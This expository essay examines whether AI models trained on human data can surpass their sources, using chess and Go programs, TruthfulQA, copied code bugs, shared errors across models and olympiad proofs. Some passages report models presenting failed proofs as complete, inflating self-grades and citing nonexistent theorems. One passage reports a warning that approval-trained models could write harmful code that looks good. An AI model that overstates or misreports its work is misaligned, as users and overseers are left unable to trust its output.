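Most positions are rare, which also complicates the idea of a vote. If a position occurred only once, there was only one human move to count, so the model must combine evidence from positions it treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues found some sign of this inside the network, where positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together.

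According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, argues that each token a model generates takes it a little further from human text, so errors build up until the output is nonsense. The commenter had seen ChatGPT report the capture of a queen that was still on the board, and then continue as if the capture had happened. In the analysed games, ChessFormer 1000 played an average of 38 moves per game without such a collapse. But it was trained only on chess, and its opponent supplied half the moves, so these games don't show whether errors would build up in long arguments in ordinary language.

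Zhang and colleagues also asked several language models questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures again improved the answers. They caution that removing errors in this way does not show that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

### Combining what different people know

Pooling works poorly when people share a misconception. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish pooling, which they call skill denoising, from two other ways a model can surpass the people who produced its data: skill selection and skill generalisation. For their experiments, they invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each knew some of these facts and wrote paragraphs about them. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not have learned them earlier.

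In the test of denoising, the experts made independent mistakes that were spread over many wrong answers. A GPT-2 model trained on the writing of 100 experts, who each had 20% of the facts right, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

Skill selection depends on who writes about what. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer has the opposite scores. On a test with equal numbers of both, each gets 60%. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that copies them faithfully also gets 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, which is better than either of them, even at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because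 it assumes that both people are equally likely to answer every question.

For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a faithful copy can surpass both only if

average of (score of a − score of b) × (share of text by a − share of text by b) > 0,

where the average runs over the test questions. In other words, people must tend to write more about the subjects on which they are the better source. The condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. In the experiments, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert correct knowledge of 1% or 10% of the total. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was close to 100%, and it rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own areas.

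In skill generalisation, no expert knows the answer, but several know parts of it. One person might know which town a woman was born in, and another might know who the mayor of that town is, but nobody has written down who is mayor of her birthplace. To test this, Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on separate facts and on 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert knew, then asked it about combinations that no expert knew. The model answered almost every question about a single fact correctly but only 34% of those about new combinations, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names and relations occur together. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score on new combinations to 37%.

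Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into skill selection, because some expert knows each step. Generalisation is the closest of the three to solving an open problem by combining known methods, and it worked least well. Even here, the researchers knew two facts would be enough and had trained the model on many examples of the same kind of combination. Their scheme does not cover what they call skill discovery.

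### Maia: predicting moves, including blunders

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted a chess program that plays like a person of a given strength. They took the network design of AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, and trained it on human games instead. They trained nine versions of their program, Maia, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one narrow rating range. The ranges run from 1100 to 1900.

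Maia's versions predicted 46% to 53% of human moves, and each did best near the rating range it was trained on. Stockfish matched only 33% to 41%, and the best result for Leela, an open version of AlphaZero, was 46%. Limiting how far Stockfish looks ahead weakened it but did not make its moves more typical of weak players, and even the weakened versions matched strong players more often.

Chess programs usually look ahead with tree search, which examines possible replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. Maia chooses its move without search. Search is crucial to AlphaZero's strength, but when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added it to Maia, Maia's predictions of human moves became 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

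Maia was built to match people, but it plays better than those it learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare the version for 1100-rated players to a committee of such players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Lichess has rated this version at 1510 in rapid games and 1582 in slower ones. The exact gap is uncertain because people who choose to play a bot may not be typical opponents, but it is similar to the gain for ChessFormer 1000.

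Averaging does not remove every blunder. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time, so these mistakes can't be purely random. In one position that Anderson and colleagues describe, the versions of Maia for players rated below about 1500 predict a tempting but wrong pawn move, and so would play it, while the versions for stronger players do not. Training on more games by weak players would not correct such an error, because those players prefer the wrong move.

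### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat leading professionals. Imitation was an important part of its training. One of its networks first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself, with training that favoured moves that led to wins. Another network learned to estimate the winner from a position. During a game, AlphaGo's tree search used the move predictions to choose which continuations to examine and the estimates to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

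DeepMind (2017) then announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned. It used a single network that started with random weights. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations. Each simulation favours moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves to which the network assigns a high probability. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search also explores other moves.

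Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 10%, but the simulations show that B usually leads to better positions. The search might then try B in 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations and A in 400. These counts become new probabilities of 62.5% for B and 25% for A, and the program uses them to choose its move. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, recorded as z = 1 for the winning side and z = −1 for the other. Training reduces

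loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(move) · log p(move) + c · (sum of squared weights),

where p is the network's probability for a move, π is the probability from the search, and c is a small constant. The last term discourages large weights.

The middle term has the same form as the loss for predicting text, so AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation. But it imitates the moves favoured by its own search, which usually plays better than the network alone. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and provides better moves to imitate. The loss also differs from the one for text in its first term, which trains the network to predict who won the game.

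The smaller of two AlphaGo Zero programs trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

To compare the two ways of learning, Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict moves in human expert games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the outcomes of their games, but the self-play program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Since the networks had the same design, this result is good evidence that predicting human moves and playing well are different goals. A superhuman player should sometimes choose different moves from professionals, and each time it does, its prediction accuracy falls.

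AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard patterns of human play and came to prefer some previously unknown corner sequences. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn early.

A larger version trained for about 40 days. Silver and colleagues rated it against earlier programs on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning:

| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
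|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Starting from human examples therefore does not limit a program to human strength if later training rewards winning. AlphaGo Zero still beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in a match. The last row shows that AlphaGo Zero's network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without search, which looks ahead during the game.

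### What self-play needs

Self-play worked in Go partly because the rules are exact. The program can work out the position after any sequence of moves without asking a person or running an experiment, so it can generate millions of games. The rules also determine the result of every finished game, so the program can't get credit for a win by misleading a judge.

Go also gives training something to reward from the start, because one program wins even when both play at random. The opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay about equally hard to win. A difficult mathematical problem doesn't adjust to the model's ability in this way. If all of a model's attempts at a proof fail, a check that only accepts or rejects them doesn't show which came closest. For the same reason, reinforcement learning in language models usually needs problems that the model can already solve some of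 the time.

Many open problems also lack exact rules. A proof in ordinary language may depend on a step that readers disagree about. In medicine, testing an idea can take years, and the result may still be uncertain. Writing a problem in a formal language such as Lean makes the checking exact, but it does not provide the steady series of wins and losses that Go does.

Even with exact rules and millions of games, a self-play program can fail in positions that were rare in its training. In 2022, researchers trained other programs specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play. These programs played ordinary Go badly, but they won by drawing KataGo into unusual positions with large rings of stones, which it misjudged. Human amateurs could learn the same method. Further training on such positions protected KataGo against some of the known attacks, but researchers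 trained new programs that beat the improved versions too.

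## Common misconceptions and copied bugs: errors that many people share

Weak chess players tend to make different mistakes from one another, so a program that always plays their most common move avoids many of them. But when the most common answer is a shared mistake, choosing it lowers accuracy. Suppose 30% of writers answer a question correctly, 50% give the same wrong answer, and two other wrong answers get 10% each. A perfect imitator is right 30% of the time at temperature 1 and 25% of the time at 0.5. At 0 it always gives the most common answer, so it is always wrong.

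Asking the imitator many times and taking a vote doesn't help either, because a larger vote is better evidence of what most writers believe but not of whether they are right. With 11 samples at temperature 1, the common wrong answer gets more votes than the right one about 72% of the time, and with 101 samples, about 99% of the time.

### A test built from misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) published *TruthfulQA*, a test of how often models repeat popular false beliefs. They wrote 817 short questions that some people answer wrongly, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tried their first questions several times on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write the remaining 380, which they did not try on the model.

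An answer counts as true if it makes no false claim, so a model could get full marks by replying "No comment" every time. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative.

| Answers | Best model | Human participant |
|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 94% |
| True and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

The best model was GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. The human score comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. It shows that a careful person can find the right answers, but it doesn't measure how many people hold the false beliefs.

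Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. This trend, known as inverse scaling, was unusual because larger models did better on most language tasks.

Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false answer to explain why models that predict text better can repeat more misconceptions. GPT-3 said that 1,241 times 123 is 14,812, when the correct answer is 152,643. People don't commonly write that false product, so a model that predicts text better should make fewer such mistakes. But people often write down popular superstitions, so better prediction makes a model more likely to repeat them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

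The mirror example also shows that small models sometimes scored well because their answers contained almost no information. Larger models gave more informative answers, so they had more chances to be wrong.

Because the researchers had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, its low score could have come from odd wording instead of misconceptions. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these control questions in every family. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. Larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse on the original questions, although nobody had used them to select questions. These results favour the explanation that the models imitate human misconceptions, but Lin and colleagues accept that some questions may exploit other weaknesses.

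Most models in the main comparison had learned only by imitation. The exception was the UnifiedQA family, which had further training on answering questions.

### What later scores mean

The inverse scaling did not last. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Among models of similar general ability, those trained further scored well above those trained only to predict text, which suggests that the further training makes models more truthful.

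Scores also seem to rise with size among recent models that have had no later training, although the team was unsure whether this holds when models write their own answers. The original explanation doesn't predict this. Scores may rise because better predictors adapt more closely to context, and might treat a test question more like an entry in a reference work than like a conversation about bad luck. They may also rise because recent training text includes the questions, which have been public since 2021.

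In the original multiple-choice version of the test, test-takers could also rule out some wrong answers without knowing the subject. Each question had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, and many of the wrong ones were paraphrases of each other. For example, a question about swallowed chewing gum might offer both "It takes seven years to digest" and "It stays in your stomach for seven years". Only one option can be correct, so a test-taker can reject both.

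The team replaced this version with one that offers one true answer and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher with two options than with five or six, and the team took this as evidence that models had not been using the extra options as clues. This evidence is weak, because random guessing scores 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or more.

The two-choice version also contains clues to the right answers. *Judging by the cover* describes a simple statistical model that distinguishes true answers from false ones without seeing the questions. It uses six features of the text, including length, hedging and whether the answer begins with a negation. A true answer to a question about a myth often begins with "No", so a model can do well by learning how such answers usually sound.

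Other multiple-choice tests have similar faults. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 tests with and without the answer options, and reports that today's reasoning models are especially good at using the options to find the answer. A high multiple-choice score therefore doesn't show whether a current model would repeat the misconception in conversation. *Eliminating Discriminative Shortcuts in Multiple Choice Evaluations with Answer Matching* proposes having the model write its own answer and a second model compare it with a reference answer.

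### Old bugs in new code

Programmers also make mistakes that look almost the same as correct code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that has to read the outlines of two shapes, p1 and p2. The programmer's code read p1 twice by mistake. Developers later corrected the line, but GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when the researchers asked it to complete the program.

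*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on 16,899 bugs in Java programs. Each bug was in a single statement and had been fixed with a small change. The researchers gave Codex the code leading up to each bug and compared what it wrote next with the original bug and the fix. Codex wrote the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times. The other 10,180 completions matched neither, and about 90% of a sample that the researchers checked by hand were also wrong.

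The ratio of nearly two to one applies only to places where a person had already made a mistake. Such bugs occur about once in 1,600 lines, so the ratio doesn't mean that most of the code Codex wrote was wrong.

Codex gave the bugs and the fixes similar probabilities, so a programmer could not have used its confidence to tell them apart. The bugs it repeated had also taken longer to fix, with a median lifetime of 265 commits (saved changes to the project), compared with 106 for those where Codex wrote the fix. This suggests that Codex most often copied the mistakes that people overlook.

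Guo and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, complete lines of code from Java projects where 546 bugs had occurred. On average, each model produced 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones. GPT-4 completed 12% of these lines correctly, compared with 30% for ordinary code. Overall, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the original bug, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83%.

These percentages probably overstate the share of bad code that is copied. The researchers looked only at the first line each model wrote and did not run it. They classified it by its similarity to the known buggy and fixed lines, so a completely different mistake might not count as a bug. They left reasoning models out of the main comparison because those models were slow, but noted that they perform well.

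### Why a model writes a bug

A model may write a bug because that bug is common in its training text or because the code in the prompt already contains mistakes. Buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model can lower its loss by writing more bugs, even if it could have written a correct program.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it was clean. Adding an instruction to write correct code did not remove the difference. Lack of ability can't explain this result, since the same model wrote better code after a clean prompt.

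The gap between results after clean and buggy prompts grew with the size of the model. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after a buggy prompt, but they improved more after a clean one. On TruthfulQA, larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

Bugs in a prompt can do harm even when the model isn't imitating a careless programmer. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes a test in which models had to finish a program whose first part contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, the share of programs that passed the tests fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. The models' most common completions stayed the same after the bug was added. The paper suggests that the models ignored the small change and wrote what usually follows the correct version. If so, they failed because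 they paid too little attention to the context, whereas in Chen's account the model responds to the bugs in the prompt by writing worse code.

Jesse and colleagues tried to improve the context by adding a comment before the place where the bug had been. A second model wrote the comment, in some tests from the fixed code and in others from the buggy code. The table shows the results for the larger Codex model.

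| Prompt | Known bug | Known fix | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| Comment based on the fixed code | 5,329 | 5,149 | 1.03 |
| Comment based on the buggy code | 6,072 | 3,880 | 1.56 |

A comment based on the fixed code can reveal the right answer, so the second row does not separate the two causes. The third row is more informative because the ratio improved even though the comment described the mistake. Jesse and colleagues suggest that comments lead Codex towards the patterns of well-documented code, which tends to be more reliable. But comments based on buggy code made the ratio worse for all the other models they tested, so this explanation may not apply beyond Codex. Codex also produced more known bugs with either kind of comment, because its output matched one of the two known versions more often.

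Security flaws can spread in the same way. Chen and colleagues warned that Codex can suggest insecure code, and Jesse and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Codex reproduced vulnerabilities from its training data. Such flaws are easy to miss because ordinary tests check how a program handles expected input, while attackers look for input the programmer didn't expect.

### Faulty reasoning and published errors

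People also share faulty ways of reasoning. Many accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. They accept it because the conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers. A model trained on written arguments could pick up the same fault, because believable conclusions are common in text whether or not the argument is valid. In a test with ciphers, GPT-4 similarly replaced an odd but correct word with a more ordinary one. This is only indirect evidence of a human-like bias, because the test did not involve arguments.

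Many mistakes that models make are unlike human ones. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands ideas in the way people do. A student who can define a concept correctly can usually apply it too, so an exam doesn't have to test every use. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models in every domain they tested could answer exam questions about a concept correctly and still give other answers that no human understanding of the concept would explain. The mistakes people make are therefore an incomplete guide to where a model will fail.

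Errors in published research can persist after they are corrected. Suppose fifty papers rely on a false lemma (a minor result used to prove larger ones) and two papers point out the mistake. If a model is trained on all of them, far more of its training examples will treat the lemma as true than as false. The same can happen with a retracted paper, since the articles that cite it stay online.

A model can repeat an error after people have corrected it, as Codex did in tests. Developers had fixed every bug in Jesse's data by February 2019, and Codex's training data dates from 2020 or later. If the training data included these projects, it probably contained the fixed versions. Codex still wrote the bugs more often than the fixes, presumably because similar mistakes remained in other code. Jesse and colleagues also worry that programmers will publish code with bugs that a model has copied,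 and that later models will learn from it.

### When several models agree on a wrong answer

Different models often make the same mistakes, so a user who compares their answers can miss errors they share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on questions with three wrong options each, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong choices were random. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% if wrong choices were random.

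Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because accurate models get the easier questions right, so more of their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

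*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looks at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did on six others.

Models agree even when there is no right answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models invent questions about things that don't exist, such as which particles take part in the "Peterson interaction" in physics. Each question had four options, and the model that invented it named one as correct. Other models, and the same model in a new session, chose that option 54% of the time. When the first model wrote a paragraph about the invented concept before the question, the figure rose to 86%, although the answering models never saw the paragraph.

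Some of this agreement comes from clues in the options. In the questions based on a paragraph, the longest option was often the "correct" one. When the researchers tried to guess from such clues, they picked the "correct" answer to 35% of the plain questions and 55% of those based on a paragraph. The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, agreed far more often than that, so agreement among them is poor evidence that something exists.

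More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure covers all the models that missed a question, so it isn't directly comparable with Kim's figures for pairs.

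A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The average model scored about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Voting is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, though it can't replace a better model. Manrique and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that voting does not help.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the researchers' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers, because if fifteen people guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

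Shared errors also make grades less accurate when one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because their wrong answers were marked correct when the judge had made the same mistakes. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong when the judge's own answers were wrong.

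Suppose a judge is wrong on 70% of the questions that another model gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. The judge would then accept 42% of the model's wrong answers as right. Adding a second judge with the same misconceptions would lower this false acceptance rate very little.

### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Human feedback can train a model not to repeat a popular myth if the people who compare its answers know the facts, but raters who believe the myth will reward the model for repeating it. Raters may also miss a mistake that takes a long time to find. Chen and colleagues warn that a capable model trained on users' approval could write code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful.

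Reinforcement learning on checked answers does not depend on what most people believe, as long as the check is sound. A program that reads the wrong shape fails a test that compares two different shapes, no matter how many programmers have made the same mistake. But a test catches only the mistakes it covers. Jesse and colleagues cite research in which the automatic checks that developers routinely run on new code caught none of the simple bugs examined. Training with such checks would reward a model for writing code with these bugs.

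Facts are harder to check automatically. In the Colombian test, lawyers and law students had to write the questions and reference answers, and specialists edited 93% of the items before approving them. One question still had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A model rewarded for matching that answer key would be trained to repeat any mistake in it.

Post-processing a model's answers has had little effect on copied bugs. Guo and colleagues tried three post-processing methods, which made the models' completions more consistent but did not significantly reduce the error rate. We would expect this result when the most common completion is itself wrong.

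Retrieval gives a model documents to consult before it answers. It can supply a recent court ruling that the training text lacks, and it lets the reader check the source. Without retrieval, only about half of the legal rules that models cited in the Colombian test were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. But Manrique and colleagues also cite a study in which American legal research tools that use retrieval answered incorrectly between 17% and 33% of the time. A model can misread a good source or find one that repeats the misconception, and no document contains the answer to an open problem.

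## Olympiad proofs: what training on checked answers adds to imitation

Mathematical olympiads use new problems every year, so a model trained before the contest can't have seen the solutions. But thousands of older olympiad problems are online with full solutions, and similar methods usually solve the new ones. Contestants have to write proofs, which markers read line by line, so a correct guess earns few points.

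### Good answers, poor proofs

By early 2025, leading models did about as well as top contestants on the AIME, an American contest that asks only for numerical answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which follows the AIME and asks for full proofs. Each model tried each of the six problems four times. The four judges had experience of national olympiad teams or the final selection for them, and two of them independently marked each proof out of seven points.

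| Model | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| Seven other models | 0.9 to 2.0 |

Of the top four models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the problems were public, so the other three may have had solutions in their training data. Even so, all four earned most of their points on the two easiest problems.

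Problem 5 shows how far apart an answer and a proof can be. Row n of Pascal's triangle contains the binomial coefficients C(n,0) to C(n,n). The problem asks for every positive integer k such that

[C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k] / (n + 1)

is a whole number for all positive integers n. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so for n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is whole only if k is even. This rules out every odd k. For k = 4, the next row gives (1 + 81 + 81 + 1)/4 = 41, and a few more trials suggest that every even k works. That is the right answer, and a contest that marked only answers would award full points for it. A proof has to cover every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven.

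Petrov and colleagues often saw models extend a pattern from small cases without proving it. Such patterns can hold for many cases before failing. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it equals 41².

Faulty logic was the most common kind of error, though most models were good at algebra. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, proved a claim for one coefficient of a polynomial and then treated it as proved for all of them. The model o3-mini often called essential steps trivial and skipped them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck, it often cited theorems that the judges could not find. Many models tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts, so a vote among the attempts would not have helped.

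Some faults apparently came from earlier training on final answers. Developers usually tell a model to put its answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. On problem 5, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers qualify and then boxed the number 2.

People who fail an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models almost always presented their work as a complete solution. Petrov and colleagues mention only two exceptions, both by o3. Models were also poor at grading proofs. Given a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while human judges gave them 0.9.

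### How errors grow with length

A full proof may take dozens of steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step proof is entirely correct about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If the chance is 0.1%, the proof is entirely correct about 90% of the time.

An imitator may do worse than this, because an early mistake can lead to a situation that its examples don't cover. Recordings of a careful driver contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. Published proofs likewise rarely show a mistake and its correction, because authors clean up their work before publishing it.

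Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the chance that the imitator errs at a step while it is still in situations the expert would reach. In the worst case, it gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, so

expected number of wrong steps ≤ ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2.

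For an ε of 0.1% and 100 steps, the limit is about 5 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if a mistake had no effect on later steps. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the limit.

Later researchers found ways to avoid the worst case. In 2011, Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed letting the learner act and having the expert show the right action in the situations the learner reaches. Errors then grow only in proportion to the length of the task, provided the expert could recover from a single mistake with a limited number of further errors. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that even plain imitation can avoid the worst case when it uses the logarithmic loss that language models are trained with. Under their conditions, the number of complete examples a learner needs does not grow with the length of the examples. One condition is that the learner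 can use the same rules at every step, so longer examples also provide more data for learning those rules.

These results don't remove the difficulty for proofs, where a single uncorrected mistake may invalidate the whole argument. But the simple formula also assumes that the writer never corrects a mistake. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but finds and repairs nine in ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of a correct 100-step proof rises from 37% to 90%. Self-correction is the usual reply to the argument that errors must build up in long texts. That reply depends on the model detecting its mistakes, which the models in Petrov's test rarely did.

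### Training on checked answers, step by step

Reinforcement learning gives a model practice on its own attempts, including those that contain slips. A common version, called group relative policy optimisation, works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts, for example eight, at a problem whose answer the developers know. The temperature is high enough for the attempts to differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
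3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The result is called the attempt's advantage.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in the others less probable.
5. The updated model starts on new problems.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

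When a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the attempt earns the full reward, so training strengthens the correction too. In this respect the method resembles the 2011 remedy, with an automatic check in place of the expert. The check gives much less information than an expert would, because it doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero, so the hardest problems give no training signal, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight attempts.

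### Right answers from wrong arguments

A program that reads only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound argument and a lucky one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training still favours sound arguments on average. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group,

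average advantage of a sound attempt = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ.

Whenever sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, sound attempts have a positive average advantage and unsound attempts have a negative one.

But the proof puts all unsound arguments together, and some of them work much better than others. Here is a case with invented numbers, in which 40% of all attempts end with the right answer:

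| Kind of argument | Share of attempts | Right answers | Average reward above or below the group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 90% | +0.50 |
| Extends a pattern from small cases | 20% | 80% | +0.40 |
| Otherwise faulty | 60% | 10% | −0.30 |

Wen's condition holds, since sound arguments reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 27.5%. But training strengthens the habit of extending patterns almost as much as sound proof, and more than half of the rewarded attempts are unsound. Training starts to weaken this shortcut only when the group's average rises above 80%. If the shortcut gave the right answer more often than a long, careful argument with occasional mistakes, training would favour the shortcut throughout.

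This could explain why models with high AIME scores extended patterns from small cases in their olympiad proofs. Petrov's experiment did not vary the training, so it can't confirm that explanation.

### AlphaProof: training on formal proofs

A proof checker can reject a wrong argument even when its conclusion is true. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean, a formal language with such a checker. At each point, Lean lists what remains to be proved, and a language model suggests next steps. Lean rejects invalid steps and updates the list after valid ones, while a search explores the most promising continuations. When the list is empty, the proof is complete, and AlphaProof trains on it. AlphaGo Zero likewise learned from moves its own search had found.

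A theorem prover, unlike a Go program, needs a supply of problems. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. A faulty translation changes a problem's meaning but is often still useful for practice, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. For the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variations of each problem for up to three days.

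At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof attempted the problems outside geometry and AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the geometry. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that together they scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, awarded the points. Human experts had first translated the problems into the systems' formal languages, so the result doesn't measure the ability to understand problems stated in ordinary language. Human contestants also have only nine hours for all six problems.

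### Gold-level proofs in ordinary language

A year later, models from two companies reached gold-medal level without using a formal language. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and former medallists graded them for OpenAI. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which the olympiad's organisers certified.

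These results came only four months after the American olympiad on which Petrov's best model scored 12.6, so those low scores were soon out of date for the strongest systems. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because the contests and models were different and the companies disclosed little about their methods or how much computation they used.

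In February 2026, an OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Aletheia were tested on ten lemmas from mathematicians' current research. Expert reviewers judged about five of the OpenAI model's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's.

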